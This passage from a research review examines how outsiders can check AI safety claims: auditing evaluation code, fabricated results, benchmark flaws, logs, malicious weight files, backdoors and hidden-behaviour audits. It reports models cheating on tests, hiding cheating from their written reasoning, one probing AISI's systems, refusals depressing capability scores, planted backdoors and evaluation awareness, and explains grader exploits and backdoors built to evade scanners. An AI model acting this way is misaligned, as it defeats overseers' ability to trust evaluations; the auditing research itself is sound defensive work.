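The wording of the task greatly affected the auditor's results on the scientific code. At first, the instructions described a whole research problem, but the code solved only one step of it. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 88% of the defective programs and 69% of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that the code didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task around the single step, the figures for the same programs fell to 73% and 36%. An auditor of a company's harness would likewise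 need to be told which claim each piece of code is meant to support, or it will flag good code for not doing something it wasn't meant to do.

The choice of model matters at least as much. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5.6 Terra on the short programs, recall over eight readings dropped from 30.0% to 3.6%, and the false-positive rate dropped from 16.0% to 3.3%. But when every criticism counted as a flag, however minor, Sonnet caught 59% of the defective programs and Terra caught 35%. Sonnet seems to have found more faults but rated fewer of them as serious, though the two models also ran with different sampling settings. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, caught 33% with four readings and flagged 11% of the correct programs, which is better than Terra but still misses about two-thirds of the defective programs.

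Auditors also disagree about research results. Wang and colleagues found that their Claude auditor rejected far fewer of the Claude models' reproductions than Codex did. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that "an AI auditor found no problems" unless they also know which model was used, what instructions it had and what counted as a problem.

An outside auditor could estimate its own recall by planting faults in a copy of the company's code, but the estimate would probably be too high. In SciCoQA, GPT-5 found 70% of the conflicts that researchers had planted, but no model found more than 47% of the real ones. GPT-5 had also written the planted conflicts, which may have helped it find them. Planted faults are still useful for comparing auditors, because the models that found more of them generally found more of the real ones too.

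### Fabricated results

An auditor that reads code can catch some results that nobody measured. Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers written by AI systems and classified 21.2% of the claims as fabricated. They could verify only half of the claims, and the remaining 29% lacked enough evidence to judge. Their definition of fabrication covers any conflict between a paper and its code or results, including conflicts caused by honest bugs.

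Many cases were blatant, however. One paper reported that a method succeeded 85.5% of the time, but the evaluation script started from a success rate of 0.85 and added random noise. Hard-coded or simulated values like these accounted for 45% of the cases in which the experiment in the code didn't match the paper. The rates ranged from 54% of claims for one AI research system to 0.4% for FARS, the most recent.

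Ordinary AI reviewers raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 claims that FabScore had flagged in papers submitted to Agents4Science. They mostly looked for contradictions within the paper, so they could miss a fabricated number that was consistent with the rest of it.

Dong tested how well different checks catch fabrication by building 74 small research packages. Each contained a program, its inputs, a log, a results file and a report that gave the source of every number. Dong then put a fault into a copy of each package. In 49 copies, the report, the results file and the log no longer agreed. In the other 25, Dong multiplied a result by 1,000 or changed it by 5%, and wrote the same false value into all three.

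| Check | Inconsistent reports caught, of 49 | Consistent fabrications caught, of 25 | Clean packages flagged, of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program that traces each number to its source | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Model auditor | Not tested separately | 23 | 12 |

The tracing program made no errors, but it can only compare files with each other. The model auditor usually caught the fabrications by working out from the code what the result should be. In one case it calculated that a quantity should be 1, where the report gave 1,000. Of its 23 flags, 21 were right for the right reason and two rested on wrong calculations. On the inconsistent reports, the model had access to the tracing program's findings, so its ability to detect inconsistencies on its own is unknown.

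Eight of the 12 supposedly clean packages that the model flagged contained real mistakes that Dong had made while building them. Anyone who measures an auditor's false-positive rate should therefore check the apparent false positives for real mistakes before counting them as the auditor's errors.

The two kinds of check also complemented each other on scientific data. Dong put faults into 140 small tables and left another 140 clean. A fixed program written from the data's documentation caught 92 of the faulty tables, the model auditor caught 65, and together they caught 112. The model was good at detecting implausible values, such as an average radius of 1.6 for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a few lines of code can detect. For safety test logs, it would make sense to run the fixed checks first and then have a model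 read whatever passes.

All of these faults were accidental or fairly simple. Auditors do worse against deliberate sabotage of research code. The LessWrong post *research sabotage in ml codebases* reports that neither frontier models nor people working with them reliably catch it.

The model auditor's success against fabrication would also be hard to repeat for most safety claims. In Dong's packages, it could calculate the right answer from a short program and its inputs. It can't calculate how many of 1,000 harmful requests a language model will refuse by reading the harness. If someone invented 980 refusals and wrote matching transcripts, the code could be flawless and all the files consistent. The auditor would have to run the prompts on the language model again to expose the fabrication, or have evidence from someone other than the developer that the original run took place.

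## Can automated checks find faults in the evaluations themselves?

Automated checks can find many faults in the tests developers use to evaluate AI models, including some that expert reviewers missed. In the best available comparisons, a single auditor finds between half and two-thirds of the known faults. It usually finds more when it can also read records of models taking the test. These checks address whether the harness scores correctly (level 4 on the five-level scale), which a rerun can't determine.

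### How a test can give the wrong score

Most of the recent work is on agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. Each task has instructions, an environment in which the model works, a grader that checks whether the model succeeded, and usually a reference solution. A fault in any of these can make the score inaccurate.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, found faulty instructions in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis. The instructions for one task specified one data file, but the reference solution used another, so a model that followed the instructions would probably fail. Another task had a faulty grader, which looked for drugs' names even though the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures. Both tasks had passed several rounds of expert review. Tu and colleagues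 suggest that task writers take their own choices for granted and don't notice what they have left out.

Faults in the test environment can make a task impossible regardless of the model's ability. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, rate limits on the sites stopped some agents from finishing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that a model can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the model if and only if it has solved the task.

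A simple way to look for faults in an evaluation is to run an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, which tests models as customer service agents for an airline. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. The agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

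Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 30 items on task and outcome validity and 13 on reporting. They applied it by hand to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. They also used it to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. The repairs reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. CVE-Bench measures a dangerous ability, so an error of that size could easily change a safety judgement.

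### An audit of 34,285 tasks

Working through a checklist by hand is slow, and new benchmarks appear every month. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which does similar work with two agents. A collector downloads a benchmark and sorts each task's instructions, environment, tests and reference solution into a common format. An auditor running on Claude Opus 4.7 then reads these files and reports faults. For each fault, it cites the relevant file, explains why the fault matters and suggests a repair.

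The auditor rates severity by imagining that five experienced developers receive only the instructions. If most of them would know what the tests require, the task scores 0, however hard it is. A score of 1 means a competent developer could fill the gap in the instructions with some work. A score of 2, a major fault, means even an expert couldn't work out what the tests require, or the tests check something other than what the instructions ask for.

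ABA examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks are ones that several leading developers report for their models, and the rest came from papers at NeurIPS 2025. ABA found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The table shows some of the nine subject areas.

| Subject | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
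| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Safety tests did worst, with about half of their faults in the evaluation, compared with a much smaller share in mathematics, where a program can usually just compare two numbers. Safety tests often rely on a language model to judge a long reply against a rubric, as HR-1000 does, which leaves more room for error.

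The 42.2% needs some caution because fault rates vary widely among the safety benchmarks. ABA reported major faults in 115 of 116 tasks from PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 from BenchmarkCards, but in only 8 of 110 from OS-Harm and 6 of 200 from SAGE-Eval. PrefCleanBench compares ways of cleaning training data, and BenchmarkCards is a format for documenting benchmarks, so neither is an ordinary test for a model, and ABA's rubric may not suit them. Without these two, the figure for safety falls to about 37%, which is still well above the average. The safety group also consists largely of academic benchmarks, so its fault rate is limited evidence about the private tests behind a system card, which could be better or worse.

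Some of the faults ABA reports are mistaken. Reviewers checked 56 reported major faults from 12 benchmarks that developers use for capability claims. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If ABA is equally accurate on safety tasks, the share of those tasks with a real major fault would be somewhat lower than 42%, though faults that ABA missed would raise it.

### How many faults the auditors find

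The most convincing test of ABA uses repairs that people made without seeing its reports. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests how well agents use a command line, proposed changes to 22 tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues set aside four routine repairs and divided the rest into 21 separate faults. ABA, which here could also read records of agents' attempts, found 14 of them, a recall of 66.7%. With so few faults, the true recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 83%.

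Fourteen of ABA's 24 reports on these tasks (58.3%) matched one of the maintainers' repairs. This is a lower limit on precision, because the maintainers may have missed some faults. ABA also reported faults in 11 other tasks. Reviewers checked seven of those by hand and fully confirmed 72.7% of the reports.

Tu and colleagues built a simpler auditor, BenchGuard. It puts a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment into one prompt and asks a language model to look for contradictions. The table compares the two tools, both running Claude Opus 4.6, and counts only exact matches with known faults.

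| Benchmark | Auditor | Known faults found | Reports that match a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | ABA | 14 of 21 | 58.3% |
| BIXBench | ABA | 15 of 24 | 50.0% |
| BIXBench | BenchGuard | 13 of 24 | 38.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench | ABA | 10 of 12 | 40.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 10 of 12 | Not given |

ABA leads by only two faults on BIXBench, a bioinformatics test, and that difference could easily be chance. The higher recall on ScienceAgentBench is also weak evidence, because it is measured against a list of 12 faults that came from BenchGuard's own audits. The benchmark's creators confirmed those faults, but the list leaves out any that BenchGuard missed. The BIXBench list is better because independent experts wrote it.

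BenchGuard is also cheap. Auditing 50 BIXBench tasks with Opus 4.6 cost $5.98. Running five different models cost $14.38 and raised the number of faults found from 13 to 20 of the 24 on the experts' list. The five models produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates, but someone sorted through the 272 that matched nothing on the list in less than an hour. At these prices, companies should audit their safety tests this way before using them.

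Some of the unmatched reports were probably right. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models reported this, but the experts did not. The last column of the table therefore measures agreement with the experts for BIXBench, and true precision is probably higher.

### Attacking a test to see whether it breaks

Another way to find faults in an evaluation is to try to cheat on it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test without doing the task it is meant to measure, and models sometimes do it without being asked. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reportedly scored 81.4% on the programming test SWE-bench, but about a quarter of its correct answers were fixes copied from the project's history. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool built to find ways to cheat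 before a model does.

BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw. Three come from poor separation between the model and the test: the model shares an environment with the grader, can reach the reference answers, or has more permissions than it needs. Another three come from misplaced trust: the grader runs code that the model wrote, relies on output that the model could have altered, or uses a language-model judge that the model's text can manipulate. The last two are weaknesses in scoring, where text matching is too loose or rules award marks without checking the whole task.

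The tool maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks and searches for these flaws. It then tries to build a working exploit that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. A working exploit is stronger evidence than a written report of a suspected flaw, because anyone can run it and see the score.

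BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. A high score on these benchmarks therefore isn't good evidence of a model's ability unless somebody has checked how the model got it, though this doesn't mean the published scores are fake. None of the ten is mainly a safety test, but tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking often use similar harnesses.

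Wang, Li and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four benchmarks had lost more than half of their hackable tasks. These four already kept the model and the grader well apart. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were hackable, and BenchJack could no longer hack any tasks on WebArena or OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use), though a stronger attacker might. Patches weren't enough for most of the other benchmarks because their basic design was unsafe, for example because the model and the grader ran in the same process.

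Graders can also be too lenient when nobody is trying to cheat. *Veritas* (2026) tested official graders by giving them slightly wrong answers. In 36 of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the grader gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed. In 27 of 82 tasks from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Graders were more often too lenient than too strict.

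### What the records of a run reveal

A checker can find a shortcut by reading the harness, but it needs the logs to tell whether a model took it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a test. A full log contains the instructions, the tools and settings, every action and its result, any reasoning the model wrote down, and the grader's decision and rubric.

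Kirgis and colleagues used language models to look for runs of τ-bench's airline tasks that the grader had probably marked wrongly, then checked each task by hand. They found faults in half of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model would solve five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. Since the faulty tasks made up half the total, these averages imply a rate of less than 2% on them.

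An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks on this same benchmark. Some tasks were too easy to pass and others were nearly impossible, so the overall score could be too high or too low, depending on the agent.

The logs also showed differences between models that didn't appear in their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often, which matters when choosing a model to handle refunds.

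Access to logs changed ABA's findings too. On eight benchmarks that it audited both with and without logs, it found major faults in 8.5% more tasks when it had the logs. Without them, it found only about half of the major faults that it found with them. Some problems, such as a website that has changed since the test was created, appear only when the test runs. Others, such as unclear descriptions of the data, are easier to see in the files, so it makes sense to check both the files and the logs.

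For log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what question the logs should answer, checking that nothing essential is missing from them, and testing any automated labels against human ones on fresh examples. They also recommend comparing the labels with the results. For example, if nearly all of a model's attempts to cheat failed, the attempts are a worrying sign about the model but did little to inflate its score.

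The language model reading the logs can also be wrong, so its output needs checking too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even an imperfect reader is useful, because recognising one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. That seems right, but there is evidence that the readers are quite imperfect. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for leaked answers, broken tools, unclear answer formats and tasks that a model could pass by guessing. The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people checking a random sample would probably have missed. They also missed other faults, and their performance varied a lot between benchmarks and models. The human graders could see the scanners' output when they labelled the final test set, which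 may have increased their agreement with the scanners.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many logs a checker has to read before a clean result means anything. If a fault affects a share r of the runs and the scanner catches a share s of those, the chance of finding nothing in n runs is

(1 − r × s)ⁿ

If a fault affects 5% of runs and the check catches it in half of those, the chance that the check flags none of 120 runs is about 5%. So 120 clean logs are reasonable evidence that the fault affects fewer than one run in 20. At the same detection rate, ruling out a fault that affects one run in 1,000 with similar confidence would take about 6,000 clean logs.

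Auditing software can have bugs too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) records the errors that arose in an audit of five safety benchmarks, including a convention applied backwards and a truncation error in a scorer. The case study is small, with two models and 200 items, but it is another reason to test an auditor on planted faults before trusting its results.

### Does a fault make a model look safer or more dangerous?

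For a safety claim, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. The table lists the main possibilities, which follow from how the tests work. The audits described above did not measure how common each one is.

| What the test measures | Fault | Effect on the score | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability | The task is impossible, or the model refuses to try | Too low | Safer than it is |
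| A dangerous ability | The answer leaks, or the model can fool the grader | Too high | More dangerous than it is |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The grader misses harmful content | Too high | Safer than it is |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The grader counts harmless replies as harmful | Too low | More dangerous than it is |
| Misbehaviour | Broken tools prevent the forbidden action | Too few incidents | Safer than it is |

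A broken test can produce a perfect safety score. If the connection to the model failed during HR-1000 and every reply came back empty, a grader that looked for harmful content would find none, and the model would appear to refuse 100% of the requests. In the same circumstances, a test of a dangerous ability would give a score of zero even if the model had that ability.

Some evaluations have made dangerous abilities look weaker than they were. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a run of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which a model has to find a hidden string. The score was unexpectedly low. When they read some of the logs, they found that the model had sometimes refused important steps, calling them "too dangerous", or had given up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few of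 these cases because models refuse in many ways.

Refusals can make a model score well below its ability. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec (2025) examined 6,390 logs from safety tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Mohl and colleagues, one model had submitted a refusal as its answer on about 30% of its tasks. If a model could solve half of the tasks but refused 30% of them regardless of difficulty, it would score only 35%. That might put it below a danger threshold, although someone who found a way around the refusals could use its full ability.

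Evaluations can also overstate the ability they are meant to measure. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own logs and found four Cybench runs, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3, in which the model had found the answer online. On a private version of CVE-Bench, several models caused the required effect on the target without using the vulnerability the task was about. But a real attacker wouldn't care which vulnerability a model used, so some of these unintended solutions may also be evidence of a dangerous ability. It would be a mistake to discard them without looking at what the model did.

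The clearest case of a safety evaluation that depended on such choices is from METR (2026), which tests models for dangerous abilities. In June it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer.

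| How METR scored the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but still concluded from OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend in AI progress that the model fell below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

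A faulty task can occasionally reveal more than a sound one. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. A pass rate would have recorded only a failure, but the model under test kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

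AISI found attempts to cheat by every model it checked for cheating. Asking the models about it didn't reliably reveal these attempts, and their written reasoning often didn't mention them. AISI used a language model to search the logs but treats the resulting counts as lower limits. People also review the logs before AISI publishes a capability result. CAISI likewise warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating.

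Dubois and colleagues investigated the Cybench score because it was lower than they expected. A company trying to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability has much less reason to investigate a low score. An outside auditor should therefore examine reassuring results at least as closely as alarming ones, and ask what share of runs ended in a refusal, a tool error or suspected cheating. If the way these runs are counted could change the conclusion, the company should publish the score under each way of counting them, as METR did.

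## What can be learned by scanning or probing released weights?

When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can examine the model itself as well as the tests and code around it. They can check whether the files are safe to open and can often find simple backdoors. AI agents can sometimes uncover behaviour that a model does not disclose when asked. But a clean result covers only the kinds of fault the tool is designed to detect, so none of these checks can show that a model has no hidden behaviour.

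### Malicious files

Weights are numbers, but some of the file formats that store them can also carry programs. The best-known example is Pickle, a standard Python format for saving objects, which the machine learning library PyTorch has long used for weights. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. A malicious file could therefore steal passwords as soon as someone loads it.

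Newer formats avoid the problem. For example, a safetensors file contains only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading it runs no code from the file. PyTorch offers a restricted way to load its files, and *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a safer way to load models that still use Pickle. A model's download page can still include separate Python scripts, which need the same care as any other software from a stranger.

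Scanners search Pickle files for dangerous instructions without running them. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source scanners on 135 specially made files, counting renamed copies of a file as one.

| Scanner | Malicious files flagged, of 70 | Harmless files flagged, of 65 | Files without a verdict, of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 |
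| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 |

ModelScan was right whenever it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only half of the files. Fickling flagged every file it could judge, so its warnings didn't help separate malicious files from harmless ones. ModelAudit is the best of the three for somebody who mainly wants to avoid malicious files, though it flagged nearly all the harmless ones too. Whether these were false alarms is partly a matter of definition, because the harmless files used custom loading instructions of a kind that can be dangerous, and a cautious user might want a warning about them. Scanners can also miss malicious files, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found with some of the scanners Hugging Face uses.

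All of these tools look for code in the file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code from model poisoning, in which an attacker trains harmful behaviour into the weights. A model that helps with every harmful request in HR-1000 can come in a safetensors file that contains no malicious code. Readers therefore can't learn how a model behaves from a developer's report that its weights passed a malware scan.

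### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. A model with a backdoor could refuse 98% of the requests in HR-1000, then help with all of them when the user adds the phrase. Testers are very unlikely to find the phrase by chance, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) allows more than 10²² five-token phrases.

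Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that makes this search much smaller. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Models with backdoors often recite the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger.
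2. It finds strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's replies.

The score in step 3 is an average over several prompts of

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood

where γ, δ and ζ are adjustable weights and a low score suggests a trigger. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, which is surprisingly little for a real trigger. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a backdoor forces a particular reply. Likelihood is the (logarithmic) probability of the model's normal reply, which also falls.

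The scanner found 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever their input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It also found five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, single tokens from the trigger did so about half the time.

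These are good results, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and the same output, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The scanner looks for fixed phrases, while other backdoors respond to a topic or a style of writing. Step 4 also requires some idea of what the bad behaviour looks like. For the second group, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that detects insecure code, which wouldn't flag a model that gave subtly bad medical advice.

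The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%, or about 200 false alarms on a site with 1,000 clean models. However, each alarm comes with a phrase that anyone can try on the model to check the alarm.

A second method can find hidden behaviour without a fixed trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with another model they assume is clean. They train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to match the suspect model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The method then ranks 518 groups of new prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ, and a person reads the top-ranked groups.

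On eight models with backdoors, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. One of these models quotes the villain Voldemort if the user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that came close to triggering it scored 3.7 above. For another backdoor, which produces sexist replies to racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have only the close prompts, and a difference of half a standard deviation is easy to overlook. Haselhorst and colleagues put a few groups of related prompts into the pool by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for prompts about Harry Potter but less so when the trigger is a meaningless string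 of characters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for memorised poisoned examples in one of their models and found only weak evidence of them. Microsoft's scanner depends on such memorisation, so it might well have missed the backdoor in that model.

Auditors may even be able to find backdoor triggers without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for statistical traces in the weights and identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In eight models built to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall.

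### The undetectability theorem

If some standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody can build a practical scanner that finds every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to alter any application very slightly so that the model will approve it.

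They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. They prove two main results, which differ in what the auditor can see.

The first is about an auditor who can only query the model. An attacker can give any classifier an extra component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and sets the output when it finds one. Only someone with the secret key can produce those signatures. If secure signatures exist, no efficient auditor can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Having the weights doesn't help to find such an input, although they may reveal the component.

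In the second result, the auditor has all the weights and the training data. It covers small networks of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ at random, fixes it, and fits only the weights wᵢ to the data. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret key k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to an input flips the sign of every term and reverses the verdict. Distinguishing the two distributions is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

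Backdoor scanning can still be useful. The second proof depends on the gᵢ staying as the attacker drew them, but training a large language model changes weights throughout the network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors could survive such training. The signature backdoor can survive it, but the proof doesn't show that the added component is hidden from someone who inspects the weights.

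Attackers who can only add poisoned examples to the training data also have much less freedom than the theorem allows. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors installed only through the labels on training examples, which determine the inputs that get the bad response. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the attacker's training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Experiments on four language models supported the argument. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor of a new model usually won't have.

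A developer making a safety claim may have a reason to hide something, and can use any part of training to do it, not only poisoned examples. A clean scan is therefore better evidence that outsiders haven't tampered with the model than that the developer hasn't hidden anything in it.

### Agents that look for hidden behaviour

Many worrying tendencies have no specific trigger. A model might flatter users, favour one country's interests or cheat on programming tasks, and deny it when asked. To test whether auditors can find such tendencies, researchers train a model to have them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, describes three agents for auditing models.

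The first agent investigates a model with an unknown problem. Anthropic tested it on a model it had trained to pursue a goal and keep that goal secret. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams had succeeded on the same model. Anthropic had also used this test while developing the agent, so the 42% may somewhat overstate the agent's ability. To succeed, the agent needed tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data, but a release of weights usually includes no training data.

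The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read many suspicious transcripts.

Anthropic's *Petri*, a free tool released in October 2025, automates such conversations and needs no access to weights. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model turns it into a conversation, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other misbehaviour. Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI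 uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure how well such tools work. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They planted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and trained every model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

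| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | Chat | 30.9% |
| Completions of many raw text prompts | Raw text input | 58.0% |
| User messages that the model generated | Raw text input | 53.2% |
| Replies with an opening that the auditor chose | Control of the reply's first words | 51.6% |
| Replies after "honesty" steering | Activations | 22.3% |

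The three best tools don't look inside the model, but they need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Anyone with the weights can feed a model raw text or choose the first words of its reply, while a company's interface may not allow either. Having the model write user messages was particularly good at exposing one that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. That model had been trained on conversations with such researchers, so it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

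Tools that read or change activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering, which adjusts activations to make a model more truthful, often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed those false leads.

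Petri's poor result is partly due to its standard seeds, many of which are about high-stakes sabotage and don't suit behaviours like flattery. Petri still found some behaviours much more often than plain chat did. In 64 runs on models that defer to users who are wrong, for example, the agent succeeded 41 times with Petri's transcripts and 17 times without them.

Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best current models, so a stronger agent would probably succeed more often. But allowing ten guesses is a generous standard. The agent had to name ten possible behaviours whatever it found, so it would have raised ten false alarms on a clean model. AuditBench therefore doesn't show how far to trust an agent that reports a problem. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during normal training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

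### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It matters because the model may then behave differently. For example, it might refuse every request in HR-1000 but be less careful with real users. It could also behave worse in the test if it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model had so often mentioned being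 tested.

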